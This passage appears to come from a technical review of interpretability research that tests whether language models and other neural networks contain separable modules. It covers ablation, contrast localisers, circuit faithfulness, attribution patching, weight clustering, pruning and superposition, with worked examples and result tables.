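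Their other controls are more useful. They compared attention and feed-forward lesions that disturbed the model's predictions and internal state by similar amounts, and the symptoms still differed. They also compared targeted with random deletion. In one model, deleting the key matrices of the first 13 layers removed 3.8 million weights, about 0.4% of the total, and cut the average response from 27 words to 3. Deleting the same number of weights at random left the length unchanged. The location of the damage mattered, although the two kinds of deletion were not matched for how strongly they disturbed the model.

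*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies the same kind of control to a vision model. It also warns that an ablation's result can depend on the replacement value, the performance measure and the inputs used for comparison.

Even an intervention that has the predicted effect can mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common methods push a network's activations outside their normal range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the change, but a serious problem if it activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected behaviour in a way the intact network never uses. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that these cases are hard to tell apart in a real network, because nobody knows in advance which interventions work for the right reason.

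Roll and colleagues therefore treat their lesions as a stress test rather than a direct measure of what each part normally does. Brain injuries also put the surviving tissue in an unfamiliar state, but the brain then has time to adapt. Yang and colleagues' patients were on average almost four years past their strokes, while the model had no chance to learn after it was damaged. A closer comparison would retrain the damaged model before testing it. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025), an earlier study of damaged experts, simulated rehabilitation this way. According to Yang and colleagues, retraining the surviving components partly restored that model's language.

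## Locating language and reasoning inside language models

Comparing a damaged model's output with patients' speech is an indirect way to look for modules, because very different systems can make similar mistakes. Several groups have instead borrowed the method neuroscientists use on healthy brains, finding the units that respond differently to two kinds of input. They then ablate those units. In some of these studies, a tiny fraction of a model's units matters far more for one kind of task than for others. Results are mixed on whether the divisions within models match those in the human brain.

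### The language localiser

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave 18 models the test that neuroscientists use to find a person's language areas. Each model read 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, while the researchers recorded the output of every transformer block. Each number in a block's output vector counts as one unit, so a model with 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units. For each unit, the researchers calculated a t-value, which is its average response to sentences minus its average response to non-words, divided by a measure of how much its responses vary. They called the units with the highest t-values the model's language network. If the cut-off is the top 1%, the network in this example has about 1,310 units.

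The researchers then set these units to zero in ten models. Intact models completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its top 1% of language units, one model wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When the researchers zeroed the same number of random units, four of the five models whose answers they print still completed the saying correctly. Across three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding, zeroing 0.125% of the units had an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

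The selected units also responded to new material much as the brain's language areas do. They responded most to sentences, less to unconnected words and to grammatical sentences made of invented words, and least to lists of invented words. Equations and computer code produced weaker responses than ordinary language.

These results are good evidence that the units matter for language, but not that they matter only for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand its instructions, so it fails at every task posed in words. Some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, but the researchers could not demonstrate a comparable surviving ability in the models.

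Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, also object that a method that looks for large differences in activation might pick out units that would damage everything the model does if set to zero. These units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and storing their values imprecisely can be enough to ruin a model's performance.

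The t-value partly protects against this. If all of a unit's activations were 20 times larger, the difference between conditions and the variation would both grow twentyfold, so the t-value would stay the same. But an unusually large unit can still have a high t-value, and zeroing it may do harm that has little to do with language. A fairer comparison would use random units with equally large activations.

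### Localisers for reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues also adapted the localisers for the brain's multiple-demand and theory-of-mind networks. They used hard and easy sums for the first and the usual stories about beliefs and photographs for the second. Only three of ten models showed the expected specialisation for demanding problems, in that ablation hurt their performance more on harder mathematics. Four showed specialisation for reasoning about beliefs.

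*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, had less encouraging results. It tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, comparing the selected units with random units and with those that responded least to the contrast. Ablating the selected units did no more harm than ablating the controls, and on a mathematics benchmark, ablating the least responsive units did significantly more. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the units found by the arithmetic localiser impaired performance more than ablating those found by the theory-of-mind localiser.

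Models may lack separate parts for these kinds of reasoning, or the localisers may miss them. Jamaa and colleagues suspect that the stimuli were too narrow, since the sums involved only addition and subtraction. They also suggest looking inside the transformer blocks rather than only at their outputs. The contrast between hard and easy sums may also be a poor guide, because brain regions become more active when people make an effort, but a transformer performs the same calculations on each piece of text however hard the problem is. There is therefore less reason to expect larger activations for harder sums.

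### Shared units for grammatical agreement

A narrower contrast within language gave more consistent results. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights. For each phenomenon, they used 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and selected the 1% of units whose activations best distinguished the two.

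The researchers tested the selection's reliability by repeating it on separate halves of the data. Between 63% and 95% of the selected units were the same, compared with 1% for random selections. They also split grammatical sentences at random into groups labeled "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". The overlap was then only about 1%, which suggests that the method was not just finding units with unusually large activations.

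Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on new sentences by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect varied from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another. Ablating the selected units still had a larger effect than ablating random ones when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

The main question was whether language models use the same units for different kinds of agreement. English requires agreement between a determiner and a noun ("these dogs"), a subject and a verb ("the dogs bark"), and a pronoun and the word it refers to ("the girl saw herself"). On average, the sets of units for different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their members, while the sets for agreement and for other phenomena shared only 6% to 8%. The phenomena within some other linguistic categories, such as quantifiers, shared hardly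 any units.

The models therefore seem to treat agreement as a category, but the study found no single part of them that handles all of grammar. No unit belonged to all 67 sets, and the most widely shared unit belonged to 52. Different kinds of agreement also shared units in Russian and Chinese. In a comparison of 57 languages, languages with more similar grammar shared more units for agreement between subjects and verbs.

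### Circuits for grammar and other tasks

Activation differences show which units respond to a contrast, but not whether those units are enough to perform a task. Hanna and colleagues therefore looked for circuits, which are small parts of a network that can do a task nearly as well as the whole network. A circuit consists of attention heads, feed-forward layers, and the connections through which earlier components influence later ones.

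They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Five tasks tested formal ability, which is getting the form of language right, in areas such as agreement, plurals of invented words and word categories. Five others tested functional ability, which is using language for purposes such as tracking objects in a story, comparing dates and recalling capital cities. The distinction comes from Kyle Mahowald, Fedorenko and their colleagues.

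To test a circuit for "The keys on the cabinet", the researchers ran the model on that phrase but replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from "The key on the cabinet". If the circuit contained what the task required, the model would still prefer "are" to "is". They measured this with a score called faithfulness:

F = (c − b) / (a − b)

Here a is the whole model's preference for "are", b is its preference when it receives only the altered phrase, and c is its preference when only the circuit has the original activations. If a is 0.8, b is −0.7 and c is 0.6, then F is 1.3/1.5, or about 0.87. For each task, the researchers sought the smallest circuit with a score of at least 0.85. Average circuit sizes ranged from 0.7% of the model's connections for subject-verb agreement to 3% for recalling the colours of objects.

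The circuits did not form a separate language network. Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they shared divided by the number in at least one of them. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Every circuit included every feed-forward layer. Excluding the connections that all the circuits shared lowered the overall median only from 0.11 to 0.10.

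The results differed when the researchers used one task's circuit to perform another. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between a formal and a functional task. When the researchers grouped tasks by these scores, the five formal tasks formed their own cluster. Two circuits can share few connections and still partly perform each other's tasks if the shared connections are important.

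Hanna and colleagues see this as evidence of some separation between formal and functional abilities. The evidence is modest, because a median of 0.11 means a circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or individual units.

### How attribution patching works

Han and colleagues tested larger models and divided reasoning into finer categories. Their six models had 24 to 123 billion weights, and their 46 tasks covered four domains, each matched to a brain network. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine tested physical reasoning and nine tested social reasoning. In each model, they ranked 1.3 to 2.5 million feed-forward units.

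The direct way to test a unit is to replace its activation with the one it has for a different input and see how the model's answer changes. Doing this separately for millions of units would take too long. Attribution patching estimates each replacement's effect, all at once, from the units' activations on the two inputs and a gradient.

It requires a minimal pair, two nearly identical inputs with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Han and colleagues score each unit as follows:

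attribution = (z₁ − z₂) × g

The unit's activation is z₁ for the original input and z₂ for the alternative. The gradient g measures how fast the model's preference for the original answer changes as the unit's activation rises. Three made-up units show why the formula needs both parts.

| Unit | Activation for "keys" | Activation for "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishes singular from plural and affects the verb | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
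| Distinguishes singular from plural but barely affects the verb | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| Affects the verb but responds to both nouns equally | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Giving the first unit its "key" activation should lower the preference for "are" by about 1.0. This is an estimate because the gradient may change between the two activations. Hanna and colleagues think the simple method is often inaccurate, so they used a version that calculates gradients at several points between the two inputs.

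For each task, Han and colleagues used only the pairs for which the model answered both versions correctly. They added up each unit's attributions over these pairs and selected the 0.1% of units with the highest totals. They included a task for a model only if the model answered both versions correctly for at least 60% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

### Four domains in six models

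Pairs of tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for pairs from different domains. Overlap here is the number of units in both tasks' sets divided by the number in either. In each of the six models, overlap was between 3.5 and 5.9 times as high within domains as across them.

The researchers also used an algorithm to sort the tasks into four clusters by their overlaps, without using the domain labels. The clusters matched the four domains closely, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. However, the researchers fixed the number of clusters at four in advance, so the result does not establish that the tasks naturally fall into four groups.

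To test whether the units mattered, the researchers selected units for one task and ablated them during another, replacing each unit's activation with the one it would have had on the alternative version of the second task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when both tasks were from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when the tasks were from different domains.

| Domain of the selected units | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
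|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning dominates the headline averages because it has the most tasks and supplies 190 of the 290 same-domain task pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight reduces the average loss within a domain from 25.9 to 19.1 points and the average overlap from 12.9% to 11.4%, but the contrast with other domains remains large.

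The evidence for a social module is the weakest. Ablating social units lowered performance on other social tasks by only 7.9 points, which was not significantly different from the effect on other domains (p = 0.074). But the difference in overlap was significant, and the ablation results were consistent with it in both directions, so a weak social division is plausible.

In an example from free writing, Han and colleagues also asked one model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. After they ablated its language units, it still gave the correct physics but made errors in grammar and word forms. After they ablated its physical reasoning units, it wrote fluently but drew wrong conclusions, such as that the heated band would return more closely to its original length. This looks like a double dissociation, but it is only one example, and they ablated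 the top 5% of units rather than the top 0.1%.

### Overlap compared with chance

An overlap of 12.9% is low for tasks that supposedly use the same module. In the smallest of the six models, each task has 1,311 selected units. On average, two tasks from the same domain share about 260 units, and two from different domains share about 80. Around four fifths of the units selected for one task are therefore not selected for another task in the same domain.

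Yet even tasks from different domains share far more units than chance would predict, so some units apparently contribute to many kinds of task. Two sets of 1,311 units drawn at random from the whole model would have only one or two in common. The important units lie mostly in the middle and later layers, which makes chance overlap more likely. But even if only a tenth of all units were eligible, chance overlap would be about 0.5%, well below the observed 3%.

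Han and colleagues tested the difference between overlap within domains and overlap across domains by randomly reassigning tasks to domains 10,000 times. The test shows that the domains matter, but not that tasks from different domains are independent. The researchers also repeated the analysis with more and fewer units. The last column below gives the overlap expected between two random sets of the same size.

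| Share of units selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

The domains look much less distinct when the sets of units are larger. Ablation in one model gave a similar result: removing the top 0.05% of units lowered scores by 15.0 points on tasks in the same domain and 1.2 points on others, while removing the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The most important units are thus quite specialised, but those just below them are more widely shared, so a claim that the domains use "largely distinct" units is reasonable only for the top-ranked units, not for all those that contribute to a task.

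### Vocabulary, format and the choice of pairs

Tasks in the same domain also share words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues therefore clustered the tasks by prompt similarity, measured in four ways. The clusters from the best method, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, matched the four domains with a score of 0.39, half that of the overlapping units.

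The researchers also found that belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after they accounted for each measure of prompt similarity. But the estimated effect was much smaller when they accounted for sentence meaning (0.14) than for the other measures (0.38 to 0.47). Similar content probably explains some of the pattern, though not all of it.

Format is harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question. Most arithmetic tasks end in a number. The researchers measured attribution at the last position before the answer, where units that help to write numbers might look important for many kinds of arithmetic. Comparing prompts would not necessarily reveal this. Arithmetic in words and arithmetic in symbols use many of the same units, and so do arithmetic and code, even though several code tasks have words as answers.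 This is some evidence against format as the explanation. Physical problems with numerical answers would test it more directly.

Some minimal pairs also isolate the wrong step. In three of the four logic tasks, the two versions contain the same premises, but the model must identify the right conclusion in one and the wrong conclusion in the other, so it has to make the same deduction both times. A unit that carries out the deduction and has the same activation in both versions receives an attribution of zero, whereas a unit that responds to the words "right" and "wrong" can score highly. Two of the nine physical tasks have a similar problem because they swap words such as "easier" and "harder", while the other seven change the situation itself.

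As a further control, Han and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million weights. GPT-2 answered both versions correctly for 77% of language items but only 3% to 9% of reasoning items, because it tended to give the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times as high as overlap across them, but most of this difference came from the language tasks, and the ratio fell to 1.6 without them. The researchers conclude that the divisions between kinds of reasoning appear only in models that can do the tasks.

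This makes it less likely that the wording of the tasks alone produced the result. But GPT-2 is nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other models and was trained differently. A model that gives the same answer to both versions may also provide little contrast for attribution patching. Testing one model at several stages of training would show more clearly whether the divisions appear as its reasoning improves.

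### The effect of replacing activations

Accuracy drops so much partly because the ablation method copies in activations from the alternative version, which push the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues also tested replacing activations with average values and with zeros in one model, Qwen2.5-32B.

When the researchers used averages to ablate units from a task's own domain, language tasks lost 6.2 points instead of 19.6, formal reasoning 8.0 instead of 32.9, physical reasoning 1.8 instead of 14.9, and social reasoning 1.9 instead of 5.6. Tasks in other domains lost about 0.6 points. Ablation still affected tasks in the units' own domain more than other tasks, which is important support for the claim of specialisation. But the main figures overstate how much performance would fall if the model simply lost these units.

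### How closely the divisions match the brain's

Neuroscientists have not scanned people doing many of the 46 tasks. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their grouping as a set of well-motivated hypotheses. The evidence is good for computer code, which strongly engages the multiple-demand network, but weaker for some physical tasks. Researchers identified the intuitive-physics network using videos of unstable towers, whereas one of the tasks is to say whether hard toffee dissolves in boiling water, which a person might answer from memory.

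The study also covers only part of each model. It leaves out attention heads and measures units only at the end of the prompt, so it could miss units that act on earlier words. Han and colleagues point out that attribution patching performs nearly as well as the best available methods on a benchmark for finding important components. That supports the ranking of the units they examined, but it provides little evidence about the parts they left out.

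The units for different kinds of reasoning lie in the same middle and later layers. Language units are also common in early layers, and the researchers interpret these layers as a stage that processes the text before reasoning begins. The divisions are therefore functional and do not correspond to separate layers. The study does not measure whether units from one domain are more densely connected to one another than to other units, so it provides no evidence of structural modularity.

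Its language units also differ from the brain's language network. A person who lost that network would struggle to read a written reasoning problem, but ablating Han and colleagues' language units lowered models' scores on such problems by less than half a point. Ablating the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues selected, by contrast, made models fail at everything. Han and colleagues' minimal pairs probably explain the small effect. Both versions of a pair require the model to read almost the same words, so comparing them cancels out much of the work of reading and leaves mainly the choice between forms such as "are" and "is".

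### Why the studies differ

The studies examined different parts of the models and used different rules for what to keep.

| Study | Parts examined | Contrast | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Outputs of transformer blocks | Sentences and non-words, hard and easy sums, beliefs and photographs | Up to 1% |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Outputs of transformer blocks | Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 1% in the main analysis |
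| Hanna and colleagues | Connections between components in the main analysis | Minimal pairs with different answers | Enough to reach 85% faithfulness |
| Han and colleagues | Units inside feed-forward layers | Minimal pairs with different answers | 0.1% in the main analysis |

Much of the disagreement between Hanna and colleagues and Han and colleagues is probably due to the share of the model each selected. A circuit that does 85% of a task has to include general parts that many tasks need, such as those that process the text. The top 0.1% of units can leave most of these out. In Han and colleagues' results, the difference between domains shrinks as the sets of units grow. Their models were also larger and better at reasoning, so the cut-off may not fully explain the disagreement.

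The choice of language tasks may matter too. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test agreement, so ten of the 28 pairs of language tasks compare one kind of agreement with another. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found agreement to be unusually cohesive, so a broader set of grammatical tasks might have had less overlap. Hanna and colleagues used only two agreement tasks among their five formal ones and found a much smaller difference.

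Even the overlap figures are not directly comparable. Kryvosheieva and colleagues divide the number of shared units by the size of one set, while Han and colleagues divide it by the total number of units in either set. If two sets of 100 units share 40, the first method gives an overlap of 40% and the second gives 25% (40 of 160).

Within a single study, the definition of importance used to rank units can also affect which language looks separable and how clearly. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found this when it looked for units specialised in English or Chinese in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in every model. Ablating the English units reliably hurt English more than Chinese in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation.

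A language model whose circuits share few units may still resemble a brain. Hanna and colleagues contrast the separate circuits they found for formal language tasks with the brain's language network, whose areas respond to both grammar and word meaning. But two tasks could use different neurons within the same voxel of a brain scan. If researchers averaged the activity of large groups of units in a language model, circuits with few units in common might also look like one network.

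## Measuring how far trained networks divide into parts

Localisers search a language model for divisions that neuroscientists have found in the brain, so they can miss any division that has no counterpart there. Other researchers start from the trained network and test whether it divides into parts at all. Their results depend heavily on whether they define a part as a cluster of connections, a group of units or a subspace.

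### Clusters in the weights

Early studies looked for structural modularity. Filan and colleagues measured it with the normalised cut, or n-cut, rather than Q. To calculate the n-cut, they divided the total weight of the connections leaving each group of nodes by the total degree of that group's nodes, then added the results for all the groups. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated.

In the network of two triangles joined by one edge, each triangle has a total degree of 7 and one edge that leaves it. The n-cut is therefore 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. The division that breaks up both triangles cuts four edges, and its n-cut is 4/6 + 4/8, or about 1.17.

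Filan and colleagues used an approximate algorithm to divide each trained network into 12 groups with a low n-cut. For comparison, they randomly shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered the shuffled networks too. Shuffling keeps each layer's weights, including its zeros, but puts them in random places. If the trained network has a clearly lower n-cut than the shuffled ones, the difference must come from how training arranged the weights.

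An earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four groups and 320 shuffles. Every network trained on pictures of clothing had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffled copies. So did about two thirds of the networks trained on handwritten digits, but only one in ten of those trained on colour photographs. A network with no special arrangement of weights would have a lower n-cut than all its copies only about once in 321 attempts. Training therefore seems to promote clustering on some tasks, though the trained networks remained "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

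Clusters in the wiring need not do different jobs, as Béna and Goodman's experiments showed. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore tested what the clusters do. They measured importance (how much the network's performance depends on a cluster) and coherence (how consistently the cluster's units respond to particular features of the input). They found clusters that were both important and coherent, even when they formed the clusters from the weights alone. This links wiring to function only loosely, because a cluster can be important to everything the network does, and it can score highly on both measures even if damaging it also disrupts the functions of other clusters.

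### Weight masks and emergent experts

In 2020, Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber reversed the order by starting with a function and learning which weights it needed. They used a weight mask, a list with a one or a zero for each weight, in which a zero deletes the weight. Training adjusts the mask while the weights stay fixed, until the remaining weights can perform the chosen function. With one mask for addition and another for multiplication, for example, researchers can count the weights that the two functions share.

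Masks can reveal a module whose weights are scattered across the network, which clustering would miss. But choosing which of many thousands of weights to keep is itself a kind of training, so the weights that remain might do the task in a way the intact network never does.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for groups of units in transformers. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, cite earlier work on the language model BERT in which more than 80% of inputs activated fewer than 10% of the feed-forward units. Researchers can group units that tend to activate together and treat each group as an expert, as in a mixture of experts, even though nobody designed the model as one.

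Zhang and colleagues report that most units specialise mainly in one function and that units with similar functions can form working modules. The grouping stabilised early in training, before the individual units did. They infer that a transformer first acquires a modular structure and then learns finer functions within it.

In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) found clusters of task-specific units in a vision model and in the language model Mistral 7B. But the patterns of important units also appeared, to some extent, in models with random weights. This may be because different kinds of text contain different words, and even random connections pass those differences on to some units more than others. Some of the structure seen early in training may therefore come from the inputs and the architecture. Researchers need to run the same test on an untrained model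 to find out how much training adds.

### Searching for modules in OPT

Nicholas Pochinkov had earlier helped search for modules in Meta's OPT models, work motivated by the modularity of living things. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* explains why methods developed for simpler networks work badly on transformers. Measuring Q or the n-cut requires a fixed graph, but the strength of the links that attention makes between words depends on the text, and the graph's size depends on the text's length.

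The project also looked for bottlenecks where one module might pass a condensed result to the others. This failed too, because each part of a transformer adds to its input rather than replacing it, so the model as a whole has no clear bottleneck.

The researchers then compared the activations for four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. At each layer, they measured whether the activation vectors for two texts pointed in the same direction. In the first layer, the vectors for almost all the texts were similar. This similarity then faded, and towards the end of the network the vectors for texts of the same kind became more alike, though this was not clear for the news articles.

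Texts of the same kind share vocabulary, so they could produce similar activations even if the model had no separate part for each kind. The project found no strong evidence for or against modules. It proposed a more decisive test, in which researchers would remove everything except the part that writes code, give the model some Shakespeare and see whether it continued in code.

### Removing the ability to code

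Pochinkov and Schoots carried out a milder version of this test by trying to remove a model's ability to predict code while preserving its ability to predict other text. They scored each unit as follows:

score = average activation on code / average activation on general text

The averages ignore the sign of each activation. A unit that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores 6. A unit that is just as active on code but averages 0.5 on general text scores only 1.2. At each step, the researchers deleted the 2% of feed-forward units with the highest scores, then recalculated the scores in case other units had taken over.

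When researchers deleted enough units from an OPT model with 6.7 billion weights to reduce its accuracy on code by about 80%, its accuracy on general text fell by about 20%. When they limited the drop in accuracy on general text to 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. They could also reduce the model's ability to predict general text more than its ability to predict code. These results resemble a double dissociation, but only one of degree. Accuracy fell fairly smoothly as the researchers deleted more units, and there was no point at which they had clearly removed a self-contained coding module and left everything else intact.

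Abilities were easier to separate when they differed more. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text. Vision models could lose much of their ability to recognise birds while still recognising other things. The method also reduced the share of toxic comments generated by GPT-2 Large from 3.5% to 0.3%, with only a small loss in its ability to predict ordinary text.

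The type of unit also mattered. The table shows the largest difference the researchers achieved between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text.

| Model | Pruning feed-forward units | Pruning attention units |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion weights | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica, 1.3 billion | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa, 355 million | 58.3 | 41.5 |

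Pythia, the only one of these models trained without dropout, had the least separable feed-forward units. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make functions harder to separate by encouraging backups, but they now suspect that it makes units more specialised. The models differ in other ways, so a proper test would be to train the same model with and without dropout.

Predicting the next piece of code also takes more than programming ability. A deleted unit might have handled brackets and indentation, for instance, rather than a program's logic. Pochinkov and Schoots raise this possibility. They did not measure how quickly retraining would restore the lost ability, which would help show whether pruning had removed it or only disrupted it.

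### Modules discovered without chosen functions

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to identify functions instead of choosing them in advance, as a researcher does when comparing code with general text. They ran texts through three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights and arranged the activations in a table, with a row for each unit and a column for each text. The algorithm sorts the rows and columns into matching groups, so that each group of units is especially active on its own group of texts.

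It looks for the grouping with the highest average activation inside the groups, multiplied by a balance score:

B = K / Σ [ 1/(uₖsₖ) ]

Here K is the number of modules, and module k contains uₖ units and sₖ texts. The balance score B prevents the algorithm from making a tiny module out of a few very active units. With 100 units and 100 texts, B is 2,500 if each of two modules has 50 units and 50 texts. If one module has 99 units and 99 texts and the other has one of each, B falls to about 2.

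The modules' activity varies with the kind of text a model is processing. In the largest model, a simple classifier used the average activity of ten modules to identify which of seven kinds of text the model had received, and was right 75% of the time. With modules from five other clustering methods, accuracy was 61% to 73%. When the researchers divided the 3-billion-weight model into 20 modules instead of ten, a large programming module split into several narrower ones, including one for analysing and debugging code.

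The modules that Yu and colleagues call decoupled are separate partly because of the method, which assigns each unit to exactly one module. The modules therefore cannot overlap, even if their functions do. The researchers take a unit's module to indicate its primary function and accept that it may have others. The algorithm also returns as many modules as they request, whether or not the model has that many natural divisions. Because they did not ablate the modules, their results do not show that the model needs its "mathematics" module for mathematics.

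Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, found less modularity. They used pruning to estimate which components of Llama 2 and two related models mattered for various sets of multiple-choice questions, then linked those components to the cognitive skills that each set required. A community-detection algorithm grouped skills that relied on similar components, but the groups did not match categories such as memory, language and social cognition. Each community of components did, however, have a distinctive mixture of skills.

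Bhandari and colleagues next trained only the components associated with the relevant skills. This changed the weights more than training a random set of components of the same size, but did not clearly improve accuracy. Training all the components worked best. They conclude that skills are spread widely across the models, and compare this with the brains of birds and small mammals.

That comparison is loose, and the training experiment is weak evidence about where existing skills are, because a model might learn a task in many places even if it normally uses only one of them. The links between skills and components are also inferred from question sets. If one set requires five skills, every component important for that set becomes linked to all five, which could hide a real division of those skills among components.

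### Why superposition hides modules

Most of these tests assign whole units to functions. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, makes such assignments unreliable. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied it in toy models in 2022. Superposition is useful when features rarely occur together, because the network can reuse the same units with little interference between features.

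Suppose a layer has only two units but has to represent three features. It can give each feature its own direction, with 120 degrees between them:

| Feature | Activation of unit 1 | Activation of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Chemistry | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If a researcher silences unit 2, French and chemistry both produce an activation of −0.5 in unit 1, so the layer no longer distinguishes them. Silencing unit 1 removes code entirely and weakens the other two. Testing one unit at a time would suggest that French is not represented separately, although it has its own direction. Rotation cannot fully solve the problem, because three features cannot each have their own dimension when there are only two.

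Units can also respond to several features when there are enough dimensions, because the features' directions do not line up with the units. Saha and colleagues stress that neither situation shows whether a network is functionally modular. A rotation can spread two independent functions over every unit in a layer without making either function depend on the other. To test whether the functions are separable, researchers need to find and ablate each function's subspace.

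### Permutation, rotation and a general linear map

Saha and colleagues use three kinds of map to look for modules. Each map is an invertible transformation of a layer's activations. The researchers then divide the new dimensions into a subspace for each of two functions and a residual for everything else.

- A permutation only changes the order of the units, so it can find modules made of different units.
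- A rotation can also find subspaces spread over many units, provided the subspaces are at right angles.
- A general linear map can stretch and slant the space as well, so it can separate subspaces at other angles.

To see why the last step matters, take a layer with two units in which function A uses the direction (1, 0) and function B uses (0.8, 0.6). These directions are not at right angles. If A's signal has a strength of 2 and B's has a strength of 1, the activations are

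2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.8, 0.6).

Silencing the first unit leaves (0, 0.6), which removes A but also most of B. A general linear map can recover both strengths. Only B affects the second unit, so B's strength is 0.6/0.6 = 1, and A's is 2.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 2. Setting A's strength to zero and reversing the map gives (0.8, 0.6), which is B's full signal.

In recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train the map so that a simple readout can do one task from the first subspace and the other from the second. They then test the intact network while removing one subspace at every time step.

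### The dissociation index

They summarise the result in a double dissociation index:

index = smaller intended loss − larger side effect

If the result is negative, the index is 0. The index uses the smaller intended loss and the larger side effect so that one successful ablation cannot hide a failure of the other.

One experiment used ten tanh networks that received noisy evidence about both motion and colour, along with a cue telling them which to report. The networks had the following average accuracy after ablations based on a general linear map:

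| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, while the side effects are 2.6 and 3.6 points. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Each question has two possible answers, so a network that guesses is right half the time, and the index can hardly exceed 0.37 on this task. The separation is therefore stronger than 0.28 suggests. Assigning units to the two functions gave an index near zero, and so did rotation.

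In the last row of the table, removing the residual reduced accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so the two functions have separate parts but also depend on something shared.

### Hidden modules in tanh networks

Saha and colleagues also trained networks on 11 of the tasks that Guangyu Robert Yang's team had used. They compared two of these tasks, responding in the opposite direction from a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli was stronger. In softplus networks, 74% of units varied mainly with one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in tanh networks.

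| Method | Index in softplus networks | Index in tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, ablating the apparently specialised units harmed the other task so much that the index was zero. Searching for a better assignment of units raised it only to 0.08. After rotation, a clear double dissociation appeared, and the general linear map made it stronger. This is good evidence that a network can be functionally modular even if no group of its units is.

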